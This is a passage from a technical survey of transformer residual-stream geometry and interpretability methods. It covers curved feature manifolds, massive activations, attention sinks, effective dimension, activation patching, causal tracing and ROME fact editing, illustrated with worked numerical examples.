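If neighbouring values have similar vectors, the shape of a curve may reflect how the model relates the values to one another. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, propose that for nearby values z and z′ of a feature,

cosine similarity = g(d(z, z′)²)

where d is the distance between the values and g is a decreasing function.

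The formula implies that length along the curve is proportional to the distance between values. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity). If the cosine similarity is about 1 − c × d² for small d, the vectors are about √(2c) × d apart, and many such small steps add up to the length along the curve. The straight-line distance between two far-apart points can still misrepresent the distance between their values, as it does on the winding curve.

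The hypothesis depends on choosing the right distance d. For dates, d could be the number of days between them, or it could ignore the year, so that any 31 December and any 1 January are neighbours. Claude's counting features cover wider ranges at higher counts, so the plain difference between two counts is probably not the right d for them. A researcher who picks d after seeing the vectors can make the formula fit too easily. Choosing d in advance and then comparing it with the cosine similarities is a stronger test.

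### Categories and subcategories

Categories such as mammal, bird and fish have no natural order, so there is no reason to expect their vectors to form a curve. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derived a different shape for the final vector. Adding an "animal" vector should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between mammals and birds. The "animal" vector must therefore be perpendicular to the difference between the "mammal" and "bird" vectors. It must also be perpendicular to the offset from "animal" to "mammal". The vectors for a set of categories form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four.

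Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B with 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy. They measured angles with the rescaled product from the earlier work on linear representations. As predicted, the offsets from parent to child category were nearly perpendicular to the parent vectors. Adding the vector from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the log-odds between mammals and reptiles by only 0.06.

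*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* objects that meaningless categories give the same picture, even with an untrained unembedding matrix. The rescaling makes most word vectors nearly perpendicular, so suppose six words have exactly perpendicular vectors of length 1. Call the first three "bleggs" and represent the category by their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0). The offset from this average to the first word is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0). Its dot product with the average is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the two are perpendicular and the made-up hierarchy passes the test.

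High dimension alone can't explain this result. If a parent and child had unrelated, perpendicular vectors of equal length, the offset between them would have a cosine similarity of −0.71 with the parent. The made-up hierarchy passes because the parent's words include the child's. Replying to the critics, Park agreed that the original experiments had too few controls and described a new one, which estimates each category's vector from its own random 70% of the words. Under this control, the offsets were still perpendicular with the real word vectors but not with shuffled ones.

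The perpendicular offsets therefore seem to partly reflect meaning. The simplices are much weaker evidence, because almost any four points in a high-dimensional space form a tetrahedron. A better test is whether words gather at the corners, and Park acknowledges that the words are somewhat scattered.

Later work extends the offsets to languages. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that in Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-4B, the differences among related languages are roughly perpendicular to the direction for their family. Similar languages also lie closer together, which a plain simplex doesn't predict. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the hierarchical arrangement to statistics about which words appear together. If that is right, a model could acquire the geometry without a separate mechanism for hierarchies.

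### Beliefs about a hidden process

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues predicted the shape of a model's representations from the process that generates its training data. Suppose a process repeats three steps: it writes 0, then 1, then a random digit. A reader who starts at an unknown point gives each step a 1/3 probability of coming next. These three probabilities are the reader's belief state, which corresponds to a point in a triangle.

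If the reader now sees a 1, it came either from the second step (probability 1/3) or from the random step (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives 2/3 and 1/3. The random step therefore comes next with probability 2/3 and the first step with probability 1/3. In general, the update is

η′ = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT)

where η is the old belief state and the matrix T holds the probabilities of writing the observed token and moving to each next step.

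Predicting only the next token doesn't require the full belief state. The reader expects 0 and 1 equally before seeing any tokens, and does so again after "10", when the first and second steps are equally likely to come next. But the two belief states lead to different expectations about later tokens. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer would represent the two states differently, and that a linear map from the stream would recover the belief states.

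For one process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs about the current state form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer of width 64 on the process's output and found the fractal in a two-dimensional subspace of the final residual stream. A map from the stream to the beliefs, fitted on 20% of the inputs, also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the fitting method had not created it.

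A second process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's vectors closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). This geometry appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the streams from all layers. Their theory allows for that, since the last layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token. The method is hard to apply to ordinary text because nobody knows the hidden process that generates it.

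### Curves or many directions?

These shapes are all compatible with the idea that the stream is a sum of vectors. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear because each lies in a small linear subspace, and they reject only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. Ordinary sparse features can also describe a curve. Ten features from a learned dictionary reproduce Claude's counting curve closely, with slight kinks. Each feature responds to a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65, and usually two are active at once.

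Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object, but the descriptions lead to different expectations. If the features were independent, a vector that combined the features for counts of 20 and 120 would be a normal state in which both are present, but no count on the curve has such a vector. The curve also explains why the cosine similarities between features rise and fall in a regular order, and why one rotation can shift all 150 counts by the same amount. With separate features, one has to list how every count feature interacts with every width feature. After finding one head that rotates the curve, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that others existed.

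Dictionaries of three sizes found features covering nearly the same ranges of a smooth curve, although some features split further according to line width. This suggests that the sparse features are not entirely arbitrary, because such a curve has no obvious points at which to divide it, and a larger dictionary might be expected to cut it into smaller pieces.

Sparse features are also much easier to find than shapes when researchers don't know what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and interventions without sparse features and made little progress, partly because they didn't know that the model represents line width and character count separately. Automatic searches for shapes are less developed. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable features with more than one dimension, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses most of them.

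## How unevenly the space is used

In trained models, a few coordinates of the residual stream can be thousands of times larger than the rest, and a small number of directions can account for much of the variation between prompts. If models spread features such as the two-dimensional circle for the days of the week evenly over the stream's thousands of dimensions, no coordinate or direction would stand out.

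### Why no coordinate should be special

In theory, the stream's coordinates have no special role, because a dot product stays the same when both vectors rotate together. For example, (2, 1) · (3, 1) = 7, and rotating both vectors by a quarter turn gives (−1, 2) · (−1, 3) = 7. A feature should therefore usually spread over all the coordinates. At a width of 4,096, a feature of length 100 should contribute about 100/√4,096 ≈ 1.6 to a typical coordinate.

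By contrast, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found 20 to 60 outlier coordinates in a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached values above 6. They also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for normally distributed numbers and higher when a few numbers are extreme. The coordinates of a randomly chosen direction are close to normally distributed, so a stream without special coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3. The model's kurtosis was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the recorded vectors.

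Experiments ruled out two possible causes of the outliers. LayerNorm treats the coordinates slightly unequally, but a model with a version of RMSNorm that treats them all alike had the same outliers. Rounding errors also depend on the choice of axes, but rotating all the weights of a trained model barely changed its loss. Elhage and colleagues then trained models that rotate the vector each time a sublayer reads from the stream or writes to it. When all sublayers shared one rotation, the outliers appeared in the coordinates the sublayers computed with, and the stream's own coordinates had a kurtosis of 3. When every read and write had its own rotation, the outliers nearly disappeared and the loss stayed the same.

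This left Adam, the usual rule for turning gradients into weight updates. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical recent size of that weight's gradient. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (1, 0.1) at every step. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in that proportion, whichever axes we use. Adam changes both by about the same amount. If we turned the axes so that the whole gradient lay along the first one, Adam would follow the gradient exactly. The choice of axes therefore affects which model Adam produces.

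Caples and Neuhaus tested the optimiser explanation in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model with two optimisers. The kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the normal value with Adam, but stayed at the normal value with gradient descent plus momentum, which treats all directions alike. Gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. These results are strong evidence for the optimiser explanation, at least in a very small model.

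However, kurtosis only detects large values that line up with the coordinates. In the shared-rotation experiment, the stream looked normal by this measure even though the same vectors had outliers in the rotated coordinates. Adam thus explains why large components line up with the coordinates, but not why a model has them at all.

### When unrelated vectors look alike

Researchers call a set of vectors anisotropic if the vectors favour some directions over others. A single coordinate can cause this. Take two unrelated vectors of width 4,096 whose entries have variance 1. Their cosine similarity is typically within about 0.016 of zero. Now set one coordinate to 100 in both vectors. Their dot product becomes about 100² = 10,000 and each squared length about 4,095 + 10,000 = 14,095, so

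cosine similarity ≈ 10,000 / 14,095 ≈ 0.71

The same coordinate can also make similar vectors look different. If two vectors match in every other coordinate but have 100 and −100 in this one, their cosine similarity is about −0.42.

A cosine similarity therefore means little without the typical value for unrelated texts. In *Latent Undertow*, for example, different prompts are on average 34.6 degrees apart, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.82. Common corrections are subtracting the average vector, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, or leaving out the largest coordinates. In the earlier example, subtracting the average removes the shared 100 and brings the similarity back to about zero.

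These corrections are safer for comparing recorded vectors than for editing a running model, because the model may use the average vector. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, studied this mainly in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. In Phi-2, the average vector is 33–44% as long as a typical stream vector, which alone would give unrelated positions an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.11 to 0.19. Most neurons have a negative dot product with the average vector, which keeps them inactive until something else in the stream outweighs it.

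When Tuomi removed the stream's component along this direction at layer 10, about nine times as many neuron activations exceeded 0.5. Changes of the same size along a random direction had little effect. Moving the component to a random direction did about as much damage as removing it. But moving it to layer 18's average direction, which has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with layer 10's, barely affected the neurons. Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B responded similarly to removal. The two OPT models Tuomi examined don't have this mechanism, because a bias in their LayerNorm cancels the average.

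### How an MLP creates a massive activation

The most extreme values in the stream are the massive activations, which appear in a few coordinates at a few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces them in Llama 2 7B to one early MLP. Most gated neurons have nearly perpendicular read vectors, but in the neurons responsible here, both point along nearly the same direction s. Swish leaves large positive readings almost unchanged, so multiplying the two readings gives an activation that grows with the square of the input's component along s. After normalisation, the input has length √d, so the MLP's output in an affected coordinate is approximately

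λ (s · x)² = λ d cos²θ

where θ is the angle between x and s, and λ is a very large constant that depends on the weights. At a width of 4,096, an unrelated input with a cosine of 1/64 gives λ, while an input with a cosine of 0.9 gives about 3,300 λ. All the affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they become large together and in fixed proportions.

Almost any token triggers this mechanism if it comes first in the text. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary triggered it in that position. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention sublayers apply the same linear map to its vector in every prompt. This map turns the vector towards s. Full stops and line breaks can trigger the mechanism too, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

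The values then persist until a late block cancels them, because the sublayers in between typically add only a hundredth to a thousandth as much to these coordinates.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also found that massive activations first appear in a single layer, layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. They attribute these activations to the layer's MLP and the learned scales of the normalisation before it, which enlarge the coordinates where the first token already has large values.

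While the massive activations persist, normalisation makes the affected tokens' vectors almost identical at the input to every sublayer. Suppose a vector of width 4,096 has entries of 1,000 and 500 in two coordinates and entries of about 1 elsewhere. Its length is about 1,120, so RMSNorm multiplies it by 64/1,120 ≈ 0.057. The two large entries become 57 and 29, and the others become about 0.06. Another token with the same two large entries but unrelated content has a cosine similarity of 0.997 with this one. Later layers therefore receive a nearly constant input at these tokens, which works much like an extra learned parameter.

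### Attention sinks

Many attention heads give most of their attention to the first token, even when it carries no useful information. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that in Llama and other common models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. A widely discussed explanation is that softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1, so the head has to attend somewhere even when no token is relevant. The value vectors of sink tokens are usually short, so a head that attends to one adds almost nothing to the stream.

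Massive activations make this easy. The first token's normalised vector is nearly the same in every text, so its key is too, and a head can learn queries that match this key by default. If the first of 100 tokens gets a score of 9 and the others get 0, the first token receives 98.8% of the attention. If one of the others is relevant and scores 12 instead, that token receives 95%.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested the connection between massive activations and attention sinks in Llama 3 8B by removing what the first layer's MLP writes at the first token. The massive activation did not form, and the share of heads with a sink at that token fell from 85–100% to zero.

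A model that has never had massive activations can still develop attention sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* describes 7-billion-parameter models, each trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with one change made at a time. The sink ratio is roughly the share of heads that attend heavily to the first token.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
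| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalise sublayer outputs as well as inputs | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Replace normalisation with a function of each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Add gates to attention that depend on the current stream | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Train only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Two of these changes removed most of the massive activations but kept the sinks. Training only on long contexts did the reverse. Massive activations are therefore one way of making sinks, and ordinary pre-norm models happen to learn this way and depend on it. The gates, which let a model reduce an attention output directly, nearly eliminated both sinks and massive activations. This supports the idea that a sink mainly serves to switch a head off.

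### Large values at every token

Qiu and colleagues describe a different kind of outlier, the residual sink, a coordinate that stays large at nearly every token. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, coordinates 1423 and 1806 exceed 1,000 at the first token, and coordinate 1423 is also unusually large at most other tokens. Residual sinks can occur without massive activations, as they do in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI that has learned parameters in place of attention sinks.

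Large coordinates called residual sinks control the size of all the others through RMSNorm's shared divisor. In a vector with one coordinate of 100 and 4,095 coordinates of size 1, normalisation shrinks the ordinary coordinates to 54% of their original size. If the large coordinate is 200 instead, they shrink to 30% of their original size. The sublayers hardly read the large coordinate. In one model, the learned scale applied after normalisation was close to 1 for most coordinates but as low as 0.004 for the residual sink.

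If these large values serve to rescale, a model with another way to rescale should not need them. Qiu and colleagues added a learned vector that enlarges selected coordinates just before normalisation. The largest activation in a 2-billion-parameter model fell from 2,800 to 640, and the loss fell by 0.003. When they instead added gates after normalisation, the largest activation fell to 430 and the loss fell by 0.006.

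Replacing normalisation with a function applied to each coordinate separately did not raise the loss in the table above, but it raised the loss substantially in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues. The learning rate may explain the difference. In their experiments, training with the replacement diverged at 0.0043, the rate used for the baseline, and worked only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. The models in the table used 0.0003. Rescaling through large values may matter most when the learning rate is high.

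### How they grow during training

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, followed these values through training in a 51-million-parameter model and in Pythia models. Chance largely determines which coordinates become large. Three Pythia-410M training runs with different random seeds had no top-three coordinate in common. In the run they followed closely, the coordinates that ended up as the three largest were the three largest after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps.

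Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, limits the growth. McClendon and colleagues continued training the small model from a point near the peak. The median activation kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. The height of the peak was roughly proportional to 1/√(weight decay), so quadrupling the weight decay would halve it. In the 7-billion-parameter models, turning weight decay off also raised the largest activation, from 3,818 to 12,275, without improving the loss.

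The Adam optimiser also helps maintain the large coordinates. The raw gradient on the weights that write them was about a hundredth of what was needed to balance weight decay, but Adam enlarges small, persistent gradients, and the enlarged gradient was strong enough. McClendon and colleagues also cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model that was trained on a trillion tokens with a different optimiser and did not develop the usual outliers.

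### Artefact or function?

Engineers want to remove these values because they make it harder to store activations at low precision. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. If those are evenly spaced from −1,000 to 1,000, they are about 133 apart, and rounding to them erases most differences between ordinary coordinates.

Researchers disagree about whether a model can do without massive activations. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested the idea that they arise because one stream has to serve as both working memory and final answer. Vemula's models have a working stream that layers can overwrite and an answer stream that they can only add to. The unembedding reads only the answer stream. In models with 160 and 290 million parameters, the answer stream still developed an outlier concentrated on the first token. A stronger penalty on writing to the answer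 stream made the outlier more persistent.

Vemula concludes that the outliers are probably functional, but the outlier in the answer stream may simply have been copied from the working stream. The answer stream receives its content from the working stream through a map that starts out as the identity, and the outlier was in the same coordinate in both. In the same study, a standard model that normalises its queries and keys had about the same loss but a much smaller outlier, with no concentration on the first token.

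The experiments suggest that models benefit from being able to switch off a head or rescale the stream, but do not need huge values to do it. Models without explicit gates learn to use outliers for this purpose. Deleting the outliers from a finished model can then ruin it, even though a model trained with gates would not have needed them. Weakening them slightly can help. When Shi and colleagues masked some of the coordinates that amplify the massive activation before attention in Qwen3-4B, accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points.

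### Counting the directions in use

The effective dimension of a set of vectors is the number of directions over which it mostly varies. To measure it, one finds perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation as possible and computes the share p_i that lies along each. The measures differ in how they count small shares. Suppose one direction has 90% of the variation and another 1,000 directions have 0.01% each:

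| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ p_i² | 1.2 |
| Entropy rank | e raised to −Σ p_i ln p_i | 2.8 |
| Directions needed for 90% | Count from the largest share down | 1 |
| Directions needed for 99% | Count from the largest share down | 901 |

All four measures would give 10 or close to it for ten equal shares, so large differences between their results are a sign of a long tail of small shares.

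In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) computed the entropy of the token vectors within each prompt at every layer. In models that predict the next token, this entropy falls in the middle layers and rises again towards the end, a pattern now known as the compression valley. BERT, which fills in missing words using context from both sides, shows only a mild version. Skean and colleagues also used each layer's vectors to classify, group and rank texts in 32 tasks. The best layer was often near the middle and beat the last by 2 to 16 percentage points on average. They suggest that the middle layers discard noise while keeping what matters.

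But much of the valley may come from a single token. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the largest share is at least M / (M + R), and larger if other tokens' vectors point in the same direction. If a prompt has 200 tokens, with a first vector of length 100 and 199 others of length 1, all perpendicular to one another, the largest share is 10,000 / 10,199, or 98%, and the participation ratio is 1.04. Without the first token, the participation ratio would be 199.

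This bound closely matched the measured entropy in the middle layers of Pythia-410M. In Llama 3 8B, preventing the massive activation from forming kept the entropy at 0.4 to 0.5 rather than 0.02. Low entropy in the middle layers is therefore a poor measure of how much information the other tokens carry.

Entropy is also a poor guide to which layer describes a text best. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same dip in entropy but finds that the vectors measure meaning poorly near its lowest point, where shared words still strongly influence which texts look similar. Meaning separates cleanly only in later layers, after entropy has begun to rise.

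### Variation around the predicted token

Guda measured effective dimension relative to the prediction in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. For each prompt, Guda took the stream at the last token and removed its component along the unembedding row of the predicted token. The remainders from all prompts were then split into three parts:

- D, the few directions along which the prompts differ most.
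- S, the directions with the most variation after D.
- F, everything else, which spans thousands of dimensions.

On questions with a one-token answer, the participation ratio in the ten instruction-tuned models averaged 4.0 for D and 10.5 for S. Adding the prediction direction gives fewer than 20 effective dimensions. The number didn't grow with the width of the stream, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192.

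The prompts probably explain part of this low number. The 224 prompts were 14 questions in 16 wordings each, and the averages of 14 groups can differ along at most 13 dimensions. On 96 story openings, D alone averaged 13.6 and reached 23.4 in one model. Guda concludes that the number depends on how many things the prompts require a model to distinguish. The result does not mean that the stream has room for only 20 features.

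The method selects D and S for their high variance and makes both perpendicular to the prediction direction, although Guda calls them "prediction-proximal". The prediction direction was also nearly perpendicular to the main directions of variation, at 84 to 87 degrees on average. Such angles are expected in a space this large, where two random directions are typically about 89 degrees apart.

Guda's interventions are more informative. Completely randomising D at an early layer changed the next-token probabilities by only 0.052 nats, compared with about 2.8 for scrambling F. But F has thousands of dimensions and D has about four, so a direction in D still matters far more than a typical one in F. Later layers also reversed much of the change to D. The intervention turned the D component by about 102 degrees, but in the seven models without expert subnetworks, it returned to within 2 degrees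 of its original direction by the second-to-last layer. When Guda repeated the disturbance throughout text generation, disrupting D changed the output immediately and often changed what kind of task the model seemed to be doing. Disrupting S affected the output several tokens later and usually didn't change the task.

F matters despite its low variance partly because variance measures only differences between prompts. D and S leave out what all prompts share, so the average vector stays mostly in F. If neurons in these models depend on that vector as they do in Phi-2, scrambling F also disturbs the level at which they become active. Discarding low-variance directions as noise could therefore remove something every prediction relies on.

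## Why the stream is a natural place to intervene

Researchers often change the residual stream during a run to test whether the model uses the information in it, because the earlier layers can affect the prediction only through the stream.

### The bottleneck and its limits

Take a prompt of n tokens and write X_l for its n stream vectors after layer l, one per position. Each later layer computes its output from these streams and its own fixed weights. The logits are therefore a fixed function of X_l:

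logits = G_l(X_l)

The first l layers can affect the logits only through X_l. If we replace all of X_l with the streams from another prompt of n tokens, the model produces exactly the other prompt's logits. This doesn't hold for designs with extra connections between distant layers.

The rule holds only for all positions together. If we replace only the vector at the last position, later attention sublayers still read the original streams at the other positions and can bring back what we removed. This happened when Gupta and colleagues inserted early vectors from a different question. Once the last attention sublayer has run, the next token depends only on the vector at the last position.

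The rule also covers only one forward pass. During generation, a model stores the keys and values of earlier positions in every layer to avoid recomputing them. Suppose we change all the prompt's streams after layer 16 of a 32-layer model. The first generated token depends entirely on the changed streams. But when the model processes that token, the attention heads in layers 1 to 16 read keys and values computed from the original streams. The original prompt can therefore influence the second generated token, unless we also intervene at each new position.

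### Compared with heads, neurons and weights

The stream is also convenient to intervene on because it has the same width everywhere, so a vector from one layer or position fits into any other. Sublayers write to the stream by addition, so a vector that a researcher adds enters it much as another component's output would. The weights stay the same, so a researcher can intervene on one prompt without affecting the next.

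Other parts of the model allow more specific or more permanent changes:

| What one changes | What a successful change suggests | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stream at one position | Relevant information has reached this position by this layer | Doesn't identify the component that wrote it |
| Output of one head | This head's write matters | Other heads may write the same information |
| Activation of one neuron | This neuron's write vector matters | One neuron may supply only a small part of a feature |
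| Weights | A lasting change is possible at this place | Can affect unrelated inputs |

Although the stream is a good place to intervene, Elhage and colleagues expect its crowded vectors, which they call "bottleneck activations", to be unusually hard to interpret. This is partly why they preferred to study virtual weights.

### The basic operations

Let h be a stream vector, h′ the vector at the same place in another run, u and v two perpendicular directions, and m the average component along u over many prompts. The table uses h = (4, 1, 2), h′ = (6, 0, 5), u = (1, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0) and m = 3.

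| Operation | New vector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole vector (activation patching) | h′ | (6, 0, 5) |
| Replace one component | h + (u · h′ − u · h) u | (6, 1, 2) |
| Remove one component | h − (u · h) u | (0, 1, 2) |
| Set one component to its average | h + (m − u · h) u | (3, 1, 2) |
| Swap two components | h + (v · h − u · h)(u − v) | (1, 4, 2) |

The J-space swaps are a version of the last operation that doesn't require the vectors to be perpendicular. To patch a subspace of several dimensions, one replaces h with h + UᵀU(h′ − h), where the rows of the matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace. Ferrando and colleagues also list cruder options, such as setting the whole vector to zero or adding random noise.

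Removing a component sets it to zero, but zero may be an unusual value, as it was for the average direction that Tuomi removed in Phi-2. Setting a component to its average erases the differences between prompts but keeps what they have in common.

### Patching a sentence with two names

Patching experiments usually compare three runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a common test in which the model completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The correct answer is "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the correct answer. The logits below are invented:

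| Run | Second name in the text | Logit for "Mary" | Logit for "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | John | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Corrupted | Mary | 12 | 14 | −2 |
| Patched | Mary, with one stream vector from the clean run | 14 | 12 | 2 |

The recovery score measures how much of the clean result the patch restores:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8

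A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means that it restored the clean difference completely.

Some scores follow from the architecture alone. The two runs have identical streams before the second name, because no position can attend to later ones, so patching those positions always gives a score of 0. The embeddings differ only at the second name, so patching that position before the first layer gives exactly 1. Patching the last position after the last layer also gives exactly 1. In the layers between, if the score at the second name falls from one layer to the next while the score at the last position rises, attention has probably moved the information there.

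This procedure puts a clean vector into a corrupted run. The reverse test puts a corrupted vector into a clean run, and the two tests may disagree. If two positions each hold enough information for the answer, restoring either one recovers the answer, but corrupting only one has no effect because the other remains. If the model needs both positions, restoring only one doesn't recover the answer, but corrupting either one is enough to lose it.

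### The choice of corruption

Instead of swapping a name, some researchers add random noise to its embedding. Noise is easier to apply because it doesn't require a matching second prompt, but it can put the model into a state that real text never produces. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this when they patched the attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 500 two-name sentences. One early head helps the model by detecting the repeated name, but when they used noise, it appeared to harm the prediction and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

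They therefore recommend swapping tokens. A swap also makes the test more specific, because patching can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. In the example, components that only detect that a name should come next behave similarly in both runs, so they get low scores.

Zhang and Nanda also recommend measuring logit differences rather than probabilities. If corruption has reduced the probability of "Mary" to almost zero, a component that lowers it further barely changes the probability but still changes the logits. Even with the recommended settings, patching one head at a time found only one of the three known heads that copy the correct name to the output.

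The clean and corrupted prompts must also have the same number of tokens, or their positions won't line up. For this reason, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) limits its patching to replaced words and spelling errors, not deletions or insertions, and excludes any pair whose token counts differ.

### Tracing facts and editing them

The best-known use of patching is causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and then restored one internal vector at a time. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single stream vector, at the last token of the subject after layer 15, recovered an average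 of 8.7 points.

Restoring MLP outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. In another test, Meng and colleagues restored the stream but kept the later MLP outputs at that token corrupted. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers then no longer helped, so its effect depended on those MLPs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about the subject, which attention later copies to the last position. The later trace by Geva and colleagues is broadly consistent with this.

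To test this idea, Meng and colleagues edited the weights with a method called ROME. It treats the matrix W that writes an MLP's output as a lookup table. If k is the vector of neuron activations for the Space Needle, Wk is what the MLP writes. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first searches for an output v that produces "Paris", then changes the matrix to

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

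Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C describes which activation vectors are common in ordinary text, and including it keeps the change to other stored facts small. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

Tracing proved a poor guide to where to edit in GPT-J. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested 652 facts that the model knew and found that edits at a given layer were generally no more successful for facts that tracing located there. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

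ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing was also a poor predictor for less successful kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact, and for ordinary fine-tuning. It helped most when the edit used the same noisy input as the tracing experiment, and even then it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

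Hase and colleagues suggest that the layers where tracing finds information about a fact during a run need not be the layers where an edit can override it. This is plausible because layers add their outputs to the stream, so a strong enough write from one layer can outweigh the contributions of several others. A successful edit at a layer is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact there.

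The location that tracing finds also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP tracing in GPT-2 XL, but instead of adding noise they swapped the subject for another, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. The clear peak around layer 16 nearly vanished. With noise, the peak was two to five times as high. They don't conclude that the noise results are wrong. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peak.

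### Later layers can compensate

A component may be important even if removing it hardly changes the output, because later components can compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) worked with a 7-billion-parameter model and replaced the output of one attention sublayer at a time with that sublayer's output on other factual prompts. In some cases, a later attention sublayer then contributed much more to the correct answer than usual.

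They measured this compensation by comparing a sublayer's direct and total effects on the logit. The direct effect is the change in the logit when that sublayer's contribution changes and all other outputs stay fixed. The total effect also includes the response of later sublayers. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later sublayers restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a sublayer there directly contributes 2 to the correct token's logit, removing it would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

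Part of this recovery comes from weaker suppression rather than from a backup. Some late MLPs normally lower the logit of the most likely token, and they lower it less when an earlier sublayer has stopped raising it. A small total effect can therefore mean either that later layers usually cancel a contribution or that something else replaces it when it is missing. Telling these apart requires comparing what the later layers do in the normal and altered runs.

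The effect is puzzling because models never lose a sublayer in ordinary use. One earlier explanation was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it.

Compensation can begin in the next layer. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. The outputs of layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

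Patrawala and colleagues changed the size of a layer's output in the stream just before the next layer read it, to check that the next layer was reacting to that output. The next layer opposed the output more strongly when they doubled it, and often wrote some of it back when they removed it. In layer pairs that showed the effect, the next layer cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced others. The researchers propose that each layer writes several candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this explanation.

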